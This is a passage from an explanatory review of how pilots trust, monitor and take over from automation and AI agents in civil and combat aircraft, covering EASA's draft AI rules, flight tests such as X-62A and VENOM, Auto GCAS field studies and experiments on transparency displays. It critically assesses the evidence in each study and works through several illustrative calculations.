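EASA also suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. That makes sense when a second program repeats a calculation, but it is riskier when a person does the verifying, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed.

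EASA has not finished its rules for AI. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general standards for safety evidence, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). EASA intends the proposal to meet aviation's obligations under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and to maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

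Reinforcement learning and Level 3 are at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) added both to its draft guidance, a concept paper that was open for comment until 12 August. This phase of the work runs from 2024 to 2027, according to Waller's presentation on the *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

Developers are already building AI systems before the rules are final. At a conference in September, EASA displayed ten, chosen from 50 entries. One of them, FOR-DEC AI, is meant to help crews compare options and notice uncertainty. It is named after a decision method that many European airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Its manufacturer, Kairós, says the pilot will remain the decision-maker, which would make FOR-DEC AI a Level 1 system. Ryan reports no tests of it with pilots.

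### Three roles in a combat aircraft

EASA regulates civil aviation, and air forces set their own rules for military aircraft. AI agents in civil and military aircraft could fill three roles, and each would leave the pilot with a different job.

An agent that recommends tactics might advise a pilot to turn away from a missile or to attack a particular aircraft first. As with TCAS, the pilot flies the manoeuvre and so knows it is happening. Any surprise would come from the advice, and the danger is that the pilot follows bad advice or wastes time questioning good advice.

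An agent can also fly the fighter the pilot is sitting in. The pilot feels every movement and can take the controls, but may have to take over during a violent manoeuvre without knowing what the agent would have done next. This is the bumpy transfer of control that Woods and Sarter warned about.

In the third role, the agent flies an uncrewed wingman, which the US Air Force calls a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The pilot directs it from another aircraft, cannot feel its movements, and relies on a display and a data link to know what it is doing. The pilot may also be directing several wingmen while flying and fighting. Unexpected behavior could therefore go unnoticed for longer, but an error would not necessarily kill the pilot.

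Most agents for the second and third roles have flown in crewed jets, because a person on board can stop a test that goes wrong. That person has one agent to watch and little else to do, so findings about how they monitor it may not apply to a pilot in combat with several wingmen.

### What has flown in combat aircraft

The table shows the main flight tests that developers have made public. In all of them, the agent controlled the aircraft.

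| Test | Aircraft | Task | Who could take over | Data on pilots in the flight reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, from late 2022 | X-62A | Dogfights against crewed F-16s | Safety pilots on board | None |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | X-62A | Evading simulated missiles | The two-person crew | Recollections only |
| VENOM, from July 2026 | Modified F-16 | Autonomous flight | The pilot, with a switch | None |
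| Saab's agents, reported in November 2026 | Gripen E | Combat beyond visual range | Not stated | None |

In Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI first controlled the X-62A aircraft in late 2022 under tightly constrained conditions, according to The Air Current. The AI agents later fought practice dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. FLYING reported that the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, subsequently flew in the X-62A. One passenger's willingness to take that risk does not show whether pilots in general would trust such an agent too much or too little.

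The Have Remy project, which Lockheed Martin made public in February 2026, used the same aircraft for a narrower task, evading missiles. Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents in simple simulations to see whether they could fly a real jet. Each simulation used randomly varied conditions, in the hope that real conditions would fall within the range. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, where the students watched them before flying with them.

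The magazine Aerospace America describes how the half-dozen flights worked. The crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and one of at least five agents on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet in response to a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the jet had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

Most manoeuvres looked familiar, but some did not. To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull back, so that the wings' lift draws the aircraft round. On one flight, an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down instead. Pushing reverses the lift, which in a right bank then points down and to the left, so the jet turned left while diving and its crew floated out of their seats.

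That fits the definition of an automation surprise, even though the agent was performing its task. It also shows why learned behaviour is hard to predict. People avoid such a turn partly because it is unpleasant, but an agent would not learn to avoid it for that reason if its training score ignored comfort. The crew had time to find the turn interesting because the missile was simulated and they had no other task. In combat, a pilot might have taken over and interrupted a manoeuvre that was working.

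All three participants interviewed by the magazine agreed that the agents had made the step from simulation to flight. That was the purpose of the tests, and the result provides little evidence about trust. The crew took control at the end of every run because the procedure required it, so counting takeovers would not show how often they doubted an agent. In operational use, if a pilot can choose among five agents that each evade missiles differently, forgetting which one is loaded would be a new form of mode confusion.

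The next step was to put agents into ordinary F-16s. Under a programme called VENOM, engineers added a kit that lets an agent operate the flight controls and sensors without changes to the jet's core software. The modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 and agents took control the following month, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). Pilots stayed in the cockpit to monitor the agents.

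The pilot can change between human and AI control by flipping a switch (DARPA, 2026). The switch makes it clear who has authority, but the pilot must still decide when to use it. DARPA plans to use these jets to test several agents and eventually to prepare pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. The programme's manager at the time, Brigadier General James Valpiani, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far pilots can trust it.

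In November 2026, the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that its own AI agents had flown the Gripen E, a fighter already in service, in combat scenarios beyond visual range. The agents had trained for millions of simulated flight hours. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they could either support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside, so Saab has more than one of the three roles in mind. The article leaves out the number of flights, whether a pilot ever intervened and how a pilot would do so. Saab considers the agents' combat skills validated in real flight, but a pilot fighting beside them will also need to know when they are likely to make mistakes.

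## How do combat pilots trust and monitor AI in practice?

The best evidence on how combat pilots learn to trust a machine with their controls comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Auto GCAS is conventional automation that follows rules written by engineers, but it takes control without the pilot's approval, as an AI agent might. Researchers interviewed both its test pilots and the squadron pilots who used it later. The experiments on AI agents and uncrewed wingmen are much smaller, and in several, a script or an experimenter stood in for the AI.

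### When the F-16 takes control

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious after a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Warnings had not solved the problem. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to one, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

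Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G (the pilot feels five times their normal weight) and then returns control. It acts when the "time available to avoid ground impact" falls to 1.5 seconds, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. That is 1.5 seconds before it becomes too late to pull up.

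For example, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 450 knots loses about 540 feet of height every second. If we ignore the roll and any change in speed, it needs about 1,300 feet to level off with a 5-G pull. The system would take over at a height of:

1,300 feet + (1.5 seconds × 540 feet per second) = about 2,100 feet

If nobody did anything, the aircraft would hit the ground about four seconds later.

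The engineers based the 1.5 seconds on flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Pilots see the system as a nuisance if it acts before they would, but the aircraft crashes if it acts too late. Lyons and colleagues call the time between these two points the nuisance budget. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, but a height that is comfortable in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive.

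The designers wanted the system first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the mission, and third to prevent collisions. They designed it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened before. But pilots can switch it off, so it helps only if they are willing to leave it on.

### Why pilots resented it and then accepted it

Joseph Lyons, who led much of the research, said pilots initially "did not really like" a technology that took full control of their aircraft, according to Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*. Pilots did not want to give up control and feared the system would intervene needlessly, according to a profile of one of its developers by Service to America Medals, a US awards programme for public servants.

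Pride also affected attitudes toward Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues heard it said that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", and found that some decision makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Supporters of Auto GCAS therefore promoted it as an improvement for combat as well as safety. Several test pilots said it would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. If most pilots thought this way, many might switch the system off even though they all considered it useful.

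Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base to find out what had changed their minds. The main reason was that the system did not intervene needlessly. It also helped that the pilots had seen it work reliably in tests, and that it recovered from a dive the way pilots are taught to, by rolling level and pulling up. The agent that flew an X-62A used a less familiar manoeuvre, turning left by banking right and pushing the nose down.

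The pilots also liked being able to see when the system was about to intervene. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the sides of the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move inwards as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over. A pilot who doesn't want the automatic manoeuvre can pull up before then.

But the test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Some worried that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Three of the 15 pilots in Koltai's study said having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said it had already made him more comfortable flying lower. This would be a form of misuse, since the designers assumed pilots would fly as before.

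Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to mark their trust on a graph against what they thought the system could do, and eleven did. Most started with too little trust and ended just below the line where trust matched capability. The pilots judged both trust and capability themselves, so a point on the line shows only that a pilot considered their own trust justified. If the pilot was wrong about the system, that trust could still have been poorly calibrated. The researchers also acknowledge that people who had helped develop and test Auto GCAS may have viewed it too favourably.

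### Three years in the squadrons

Researchers then followed F-16 pilots who had no part in developing the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of surveys and interviews.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied widely, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
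| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, still judged that most pilots trusted it appropriately at that stage. Pilots attributed faults to the hardware, and activations did not damage the system's reputation. Instructors later added it to the training course. Pilots also practised with a related function that flies the recovery on request, so they knew what an automatic recovery felt like.

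Stories of lives saved had a large effect. The turning point came when pilots saw a cockpit video of a student who had lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The F-16 rolled upright and started to climb, and the student woke up and pulled harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes what seems to be the same event, in May 2016, and reports that the pilot, from an allied air force, later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

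Pilots' trust rose as evidence of good performance accumulated, as calibrated trust should. But about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, so they based their trust on training, other people's experience and a memorable video. A video of one success shows what the system can do, but not how often it fails. The groups also shrank each year, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to take part.

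By the third year, squadron pilots were also using the chevrons for a new purpose, strafing (diving at a target on the ground and firing the gun), in both training and operations. Some of the test pilots had worried about something like this. It isn't necessarily misuse, because a pilot who pulls out of the dive before the chevrons meet may be safer than one who judges the height by eye. To find out, Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would measure how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons.

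### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, but Lockheed Martin's describes events in 2019 and 2020 as still planned, so the current number may well be higher.

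A count of saves depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. An unconscious pilot close to the ground would almost certainly have died, but a distracted one might have looked up in time. One pilot told Service to America Medals that the unexpected recovery had prompted him to pull up hard himself, so he and the system both contributed. The counts also don't show how often the system intervened needlessly, which pilots had feared.

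Even so, it is unusually strong evidence that pilots can benefit from trusting automation, because they would have lost the system's protection if they had switched it off. Other forces are adopting the system. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy will start fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Lockheed Martin will supply it for Israel's F-16s, the Israeli news site Walla reported in *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

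*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by ASASI, an Australian society of air safety investigators, uses the system's long delay to argue that distrust of automation can kill. Its other example is the 2015 crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven people. The crew became disoriented in fog at night and set up the automatic hover, but engaged it far too late.

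Both examples have other possible explanations. Auto GCAS also suffered from funding problems and changing support from government agencies. The Black Hawk crew may have trusted the automatic hover but been too disoriented to realise they needed it. We cannot tell from a late button press whether a crew distrusted the automation or had poor situation awareness.

### Watching an agent fly a dogfight

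A pilot hardly needs to monitor Auto GCAS, because it acts only for a few seconds when a crash is imminent. But an AI agent that flies a dogfight controls the aircraft throughout the fight so that the pilot can do other work. The pilot therefore has to decide how much attention to give the agent.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied how pilots trust and monitor AI during real flights. Nine evaluation pilots, supplied by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, took part in an experiment with nine short combat scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed other parts of the mission. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance on the mission task.

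The researchers wanted to measure trust as it changed, without interrupting the pilot to ask about it. They identified three possible signs: how often the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot checked on it, and how hard the pilot was working. All three can plausibly reflect trust, but they can also change for other reasons.

| Measure | What low trust might look like | What else could cause it |
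|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | The pilot takes control more often | The agent flew badly, or the safety rules required a takeover |
| Checks on the agent | The pilot looks at it more often | The mission task left the pilot with spare time |
| Workload | It rises as the pilot tries to follow the fight | The mission task became harder |

A pilot who rarely looks at the agent may trust it, or may be too busy to look. Measuring workload at the same time helps to distinguish these cases, because a pilot who rarely looks when workload is low is more likely to trust the agent. But when workload is high, a pilot who trusts the agent and one who doubts it but has no attention to spare could still produce the same readings.

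Whether a pilot disengages an AI agent also depends on the situation, as it did in the civil flight tests by Wang and colleagues. A fighter pilot might let the agent make a violent turn at 20,000 feet but take over if it made the same turn at 2,000 feet.

Highland and colleagues compared their measures of trust with traditional questionnaires. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or the right amount. The researchers say later work will have to determine that.

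Workload also changes within a single fight. Thompson (2022) examined how a pilot's workload responds to the phase of a dogfight, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, in a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*. Averaging a measure of trust over the whole fight could hide differences between phases. A pilot might check the agent often while the opponent is far away and hardly at all when the two aircraft are close together and a mistake would be most dangerous.

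### Directing the pilot's attention

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an "attention calibration system" meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring AI agents and doing other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the researchers only simulated the agents' control of it. They tracked pilots' eye and head movements as the pilots worked on tasks related to the fight, with and without the system. With it, pilots performed better on their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

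The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size or the number of pilots, so it is hard to judge how useful the system would be. Better task performance at lower workload would clearly help, provided the pilots still noticed the agents' mistakes. More trust helps only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

Simulating the agents lets the researchers test the display without waiting for an agent that is safe enough to fly, and give every pilot similar manoeuvres. But a simulated agent may not make the strange choices that a learned one does, and monitoring matters most when an agent makes such choices.

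### One unreliable wingman among four

A pilot with several uncrewed wingmen has to decide how much to trust each of them. In some laboratory studies, one unreliable machine reduced people's trust in all the others, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that Lyons and four colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 13 current and retired fighter pilots.

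Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator with four uncrewed wingmen. The pilots watched the wingmen for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one wingman to attack a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable wingman, and in the other two all the wingmen worked perfectly.

The unreliable wingman did not significantly reduce trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase the pilots' workload. Pilots who trusted a wingman more reported less workload. The researchers also gave the wingmen different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

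The researchers suggest that experienced pilots can judge each wingman on its own performance. This is plausible, since fighter pilots are used to working with colleagues of varying ability. But a non-significant result does not show there was no effect, especially with so few participants.

Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers measured how much each pilot's trust in the reliable wingmen fell when an unreliable one was present, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the average fall was zero and that individual pilots varied around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The usual 95% margin of error for 13 pilots would be:

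2.18 × 10 ÷ √13 = about 6 points

The data would then be compatible with a true fall of 6 points, no change, or a rise of 6 points. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider medium-sized, a study like this would miss it about six times in ten. Each pilot rated many wingmen, which makes each pilot's average more precise, but the study had only 13 pilots.

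To support the claim of no effect, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest loss of trust that would not matter, and then show that the margin of error excluded anything larger. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that other researchers need to repeat the study. Still, a large pull-down effect seems unlikely among pilots like these in this kind of task.

Pilots also need to know why a wingman failed before they can decide whether to trust the others, so judging each one separately may not always be right. If one wingman has a damaged sensor, its mistakes give little reason to distrust the other three. But if all four run the same learned software, an error by one may reveal a weakness they share. A pilot who still fully trusted the others would then be making a mistake, even though that would count as good judgement in the experiment.

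### When the wingmen's advice is wrong

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025), of the simulator company CAE, studied the advice that uncrewed wingmen give. They tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each person used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four uncrewed wingmen on a mission against enemy air defences.

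Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys. The tablet combined the wingmen's sensor readings into a confidence score, and participants were supposed to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score against each wingman's readings. An experimenter controlled whether the scores were accurate, so the study did not test a real AI. After each decision, participants received a report on whether they had been right, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission.

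Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where most or all of the advice was good and 2.37 in the other two. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly when the advice was good. They clearly noticed the difference, but they could use the result of one recommendation to adjust their trust in the next. A pilot in combat may not be able to do this, because a pilot who attacks a decoy may not find out until after the mission, if at all.

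Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early advice anchors trust, so people keep their first impression even if the quality of the advice changes. This would matter because pilots would keep trusting a wingman whose sensor had failed halfway through a mission. However, the paper describes two of the four missions inconsistently.

| Mission | Advice, according to the results | Advice, according to the design table | Trust |
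|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 wrong, then 2 right | 3 wrong, then 2 right | Low |
| 2 | All 5 right | All 5 right | High |
| 3 | 3 right, then 2 wrong | **All 5 wrong** | High |
| 4 | All 5 wrong | **2 right, then 3 wrong** | Low |

The version in the results is more plausible, because people would be unlikely to trust the advice and perform well when all of it was wrong. It still supports anchoring only weakly, because mission 3 had more correct advice than mission 1 as well as a better start. Each mission's average also includes ratings from before the advice changed, so it cannot show how quickly people adjusted afterwards. A better test would give everyone the same number of correct recommendations in different orders and compare their ratings after the change.

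The trust ratings during the missions were not significantly related to performance. Scores on a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with correct identifications (0.41) and with following the advice (0.48). This may be because people who had just done well gave the wingmen some of the credit.

Scielzo and Lin had also hoped to detect trust from physical signs, but they lost much of the data because experimenters made mistakes and the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. The pilots' heart rates differed significantly around the moments when they learned whether they had been right. But the difference was less than a tenth of the normal variation, so it would do little to show whether a particular pilot trusted the system at a particular moment.

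### Judging trust by what pilots do

A French Air Force study comes closest to measuring whether trust was appropriate. Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, in *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, had four Mirage 2000 pilots fly a simulated bombing mission with a route-planning aid called PathOptim. The aid used genetic fuzzy trees, which are sets of rules that a computer improves by trying variations and keeping the better ones. It offered a safe route around enemy missiles, a fast route through them, and a compromise.

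New threats appeared during the flight. When the aid could help, pilots were supposed to refresh it, choose a route and follow it. But the aid did not take account of soldiers with rocket launchers, and the researchers had told the pilots about this limitation. For each event, they classified the pilot's behaviour:

- **Trust:** The aid could help, and the pilot used it.
- **Undertrust:** The aid could help, but the pilot ignored it or refreshed it without following a route.
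- **Overtrust:** The pilot kept relying on an old route that needed refreshing, or refreshed the aid for a threat it could not detect.

All the pilots bombed the target and survived. They followed one of the aid's routes for 62% to 73% of the flight. Their behaviour was classified as trust in 33% to 82% of events, depending on the pilot, and this percentage tended to be higher for pilots who had more events. Those pilots may have learned to use the aid better with practice. But each pilot had only six to 13 events, so reclassifying one event would change a pilot's percentage by about 8 to 17 points.

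This method improves on a questionnaire or a count of glances because it takes into account whether the aid was useful at the time. But it still involves guessing what the pilot was thinking. A pilot who forgot to refresh the route because an enemy fighter had appeared would count as trusting the aid too much. Refreshing the aid when it could not help might be a harmless habit. A pilot who rejected a suggested route because they knew a better one would seem to trust the aid too little, although the decision was sensible.

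Donnot and colleagues used these events mainly to find ways to improve the aid. For example, they recommended telling pilots how far they could stray from a route, or how late they could be, before it stopped being valid. A study of four pilots is better suited to finding such improvements than to estimating how common overtrust is.

### How much checking is enough?

It is harder to set a standard for a pilot who watches an agent continuously. The right amount of checking depends on how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes and how long the pilot has to notice them. In a simple model, the pilot looks at the agent at regular intervals and recognises any mistake that is visible:

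chance of catching a mistake = time available to catch it ÷ time between checks

Suppose each of the agent's mistakes is visible for six seconds before it is too late to take over. A pilot who checks every five seconds will always catch it. A pilot who checks every 15 seconds will catch 40% of such mistakes (6 ÷ 15) and miss 60%. If the agent makes one such mistake in 1,000 fights, the second pilot will miss one in about 1,700 fights, which might be acceptable in a war if the attention freed by checking less often helps to win the others. If the agent makes one such mistake in 20 fights, that pilot will miss one in about 33, which is too many.

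The same eye movements could therefore show good calibration with one agent and complacency with another. An eye tracker measures only the time between checks, so researchers also need to know how often the agent fails and how quickly its mistakes become dangerous. No agreed measure yet combines these with pilots' behaviour. Real mistakes are also harder to recognise than the model assumes, particularly if the agent often makes unusual but safe manoeuvres.

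None of these experiments on agents, aids and wingmen involved a real enemy. In combat, an opponent might deliberately create situations that the agent handles badly, and a pilot who takes over needlessly might be shot down. Fear could make pilots check the agent constantly or leave them with no attention to spare for it. Live flights reproduce the physical strain of combat manoeuvres, and mistakes in them can have real consequences, but a simulator is a safer place to let an agent fail.

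The choice of pilots could bias the results either way. Test pilots learn to be sceptical of new systems, so they may check an agent more than a squadron pilot would. But people who volunteer to fly with an agent, or help to develop it, may like it more than most. Auto GCAS is the one case where we can compare the two groups. Its test pilots, who typically had about two and a half years of experience with it, had come to trust it nearly as much as they thought it deserved. Squadron pilots had moderate trust at best in the first year of the field study, and took until the third to reach a similar view. The opinions of experienced test pilots may therefore be a reasonable guide to how pilots will eventually feel about an AI agent, but not to how they will use it at first.

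## Do explanations, confidence displays and voluntary handovers help?

F-16 pilots liked the chevrons partly because they could see when the collision avoidance system was about to take over. Designers often propose this kind of transparency as a remedy for automation surprises and poor reliance. Transparent automation shows more of its state, reasons and intentions.

### The argument for transparency

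The argument has three premises:

1. Surprises happen because pilots cannot see part of the automation's state.
2. A display that shows this state lets pilots correct their mental model.
3. Pilots with a better mental model rely on the automation when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

If all three are true, showing more should improve reliance.

Hidden state explains some surprises. In the 1989 altitude incident, the outcome depended on a stored number that no display showed. But hidden state doesn't explain the business jet's climb on a false glideslope signal, where the fault was in the autopilot's data.

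A display can correct a pilot's mental model only if the pilot looks at it and has time to interpret it. Pilots often miss mode changes even when the display highlights them, and every extra display competes for their attention.

The link between understanding and reliance is also uncertain. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine knew which other signs of fire to look for but didn't use them. In the EEG experiment, heat maps showing what the AI had used did not significantly change reliance. We therefore need experiments that test whether people who see more information also make better decisions.

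### Showing how confident the aid is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an AI aid, based on a neural network, that helped pilots detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes this as a trend display that showed the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

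Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Reversing matters because ice can stall either the wing or the tail, and the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot who follows the wrong advice makes the stall worse until they switch to the other recovery.

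In a related experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, a display of the icing problem, or a display of commands for handling it. Accurate information helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

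An overall reliability figure can't tell a pilot which advice to reject. Suppose an aid is right in 70% of icing encounters and a pilot alone would be right in 60%. Knowing only these figures, the pilot should always follow the aid. Now suppose the aid reports high confidence in half the encounters and is right in 95% of those, but is right in only 45% of the rest. A pilot who follows it only when its confidence is high will be right in:

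½ × 95% + ½ × 60% = 77.5% of encounters

The gain disappears if the aid is right 70% of the time whatever confidence level it displays. The same pilot would then be right in only 65% of encounters (½ × 70% + ½ × 60%). Designers therefore have to test the confidence level as carefully as the advice, particularly in conditions missing from the training data.

McGuirl and Sarter's result is the best evidence here for showing pilots more information, because their study measured what happened to the aircraft. But their pilots had 28 approaches in which to practise using the display, while an airline pilot may go years without flying into severe icing.

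An aid may not need to display its confidence all the time. Taylor cites an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which four cues about an aid's quality all improved trust calibration. They recommend showing a cue only when the person clearly trusts the aid too much or too little. The difficulty is that the system then has to detect when this happens.

### An extra panel for Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency together with the method of handover. Their 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at a desktop computer. Each completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display (transparent or opaque) and handover (voluntary or forced). The automation was conventional and performed the tasks about as well as a novice, with target scores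 of 85% for tracking and 80% for the other three tasks.

The transparent display added a panel on the right of the screen that showed the aviator's estimated workload over the past ten seconds, a forecast for the next five, and the thresholds at which the system would take over a task or give one back. Aviators could also use the panel to adjust how the system made these decisions. The software estimated workload by looking up a score for whichever of 192 combinations of tasks was active, not by measuring the aviator.

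In the opaque condition, the panel disappeared and only the automation switches remained, in the lower left corner, so the comparison was between two particular screen layouts. The panel showed when the automation would act, but not how well it was doing each task.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and reduced comprehension, but the averages they report support only the claim about comprehension. The table below combines the voluntary and forced sessions.

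| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the session (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for monitoring warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Anticipating what comes next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

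Aviators felt no busier with the panel. They were better at multitasking and monitoring the lights, and much better at anticipating what came next, and only their comprehension was worse.

The conflict probably comes from the scoring. Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. An efficiency of 0.80 became −0.80. The two displays differed on the combined test (p = 0.002), but the researchers then seem to have read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. The report is also inconsistent about anticipation, crediting the opaque display in some places and the transparent one in others. Unless the averages are wrong, the study does not show that transparency raises workload.

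Clutter may have caused the fall in comprehension. One comprehension question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and aviators who looked at the panel may have looked less at the switches on the other side of the screen. To separate the effect of clutter from that of transparency, researchers could add an equally large panel of irrelevant information, or put the thresholds beside the switches.

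The improvement in anticipation is also hard to interpret, because one of the questions used to measure it was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with understanding the automation.

### Explanations on request

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays for demanding phases of flight, with explanations given in training, in quieter phases or when the pilot asks. This would reduce clutter whatever caused their result, but explanations on request help only if pilots ask at the right moments.

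In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this with 161 students in two experiments. For each mission, the students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from a conventional aid whose recommendations were right 80% of the time. A fuller display showed how the aid had scored the vehicles. If the aid had not accounted for the rain, for instance, its graph had no rain symbol, so a careful student could catch the mistake.

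Students who could choose opened the fuller display on 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never opened it. In the first experiment, they opened it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate with the choice than with either fixed display.

The researchers also pooled six of their experiments that compared the two fixed displays. People who always saw the fuller display accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. A detailed explanation may make even a wrong recommendation look well founded.

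*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that Sargent and colleagues found a similar pattern across 89 experiments. Transparency reduced errors and improved situation awareness, but possibly increased over-reliance when the system was wrong. Transparency is meant to help people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, but so far the evidence is much stronger that it helps them accept good advice.

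### Explaining AI advice to airline pilots

The German research centre DLR is developing an AI-based assistant that monitors conditions along the route and suggests alternative airports. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, tested it with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. One group saw more explanatory detail than the other, but the two groups' trust ratings hardly differed, except that in the second session the group with more detail felt more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately.

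One difference among many ratings could easily arise by chance. If explanations had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus (2026) similarly interprets a comparison of two versions of the assistant to mean that extra transparency helps pilots judge whether their trust is appropriate, without necessarily increasing that trust. Helping pilots make this judgment is a better goal than increasing trust, but a pilot can feel well informed and still follow bad advice. A stronger test would include some wrong recommendations and count how many the pilots rejected.

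DLR (2025) also used the JARVIS simulator study described earlier to find out how much the 21 commercial pilots in it needed to know about the AI.

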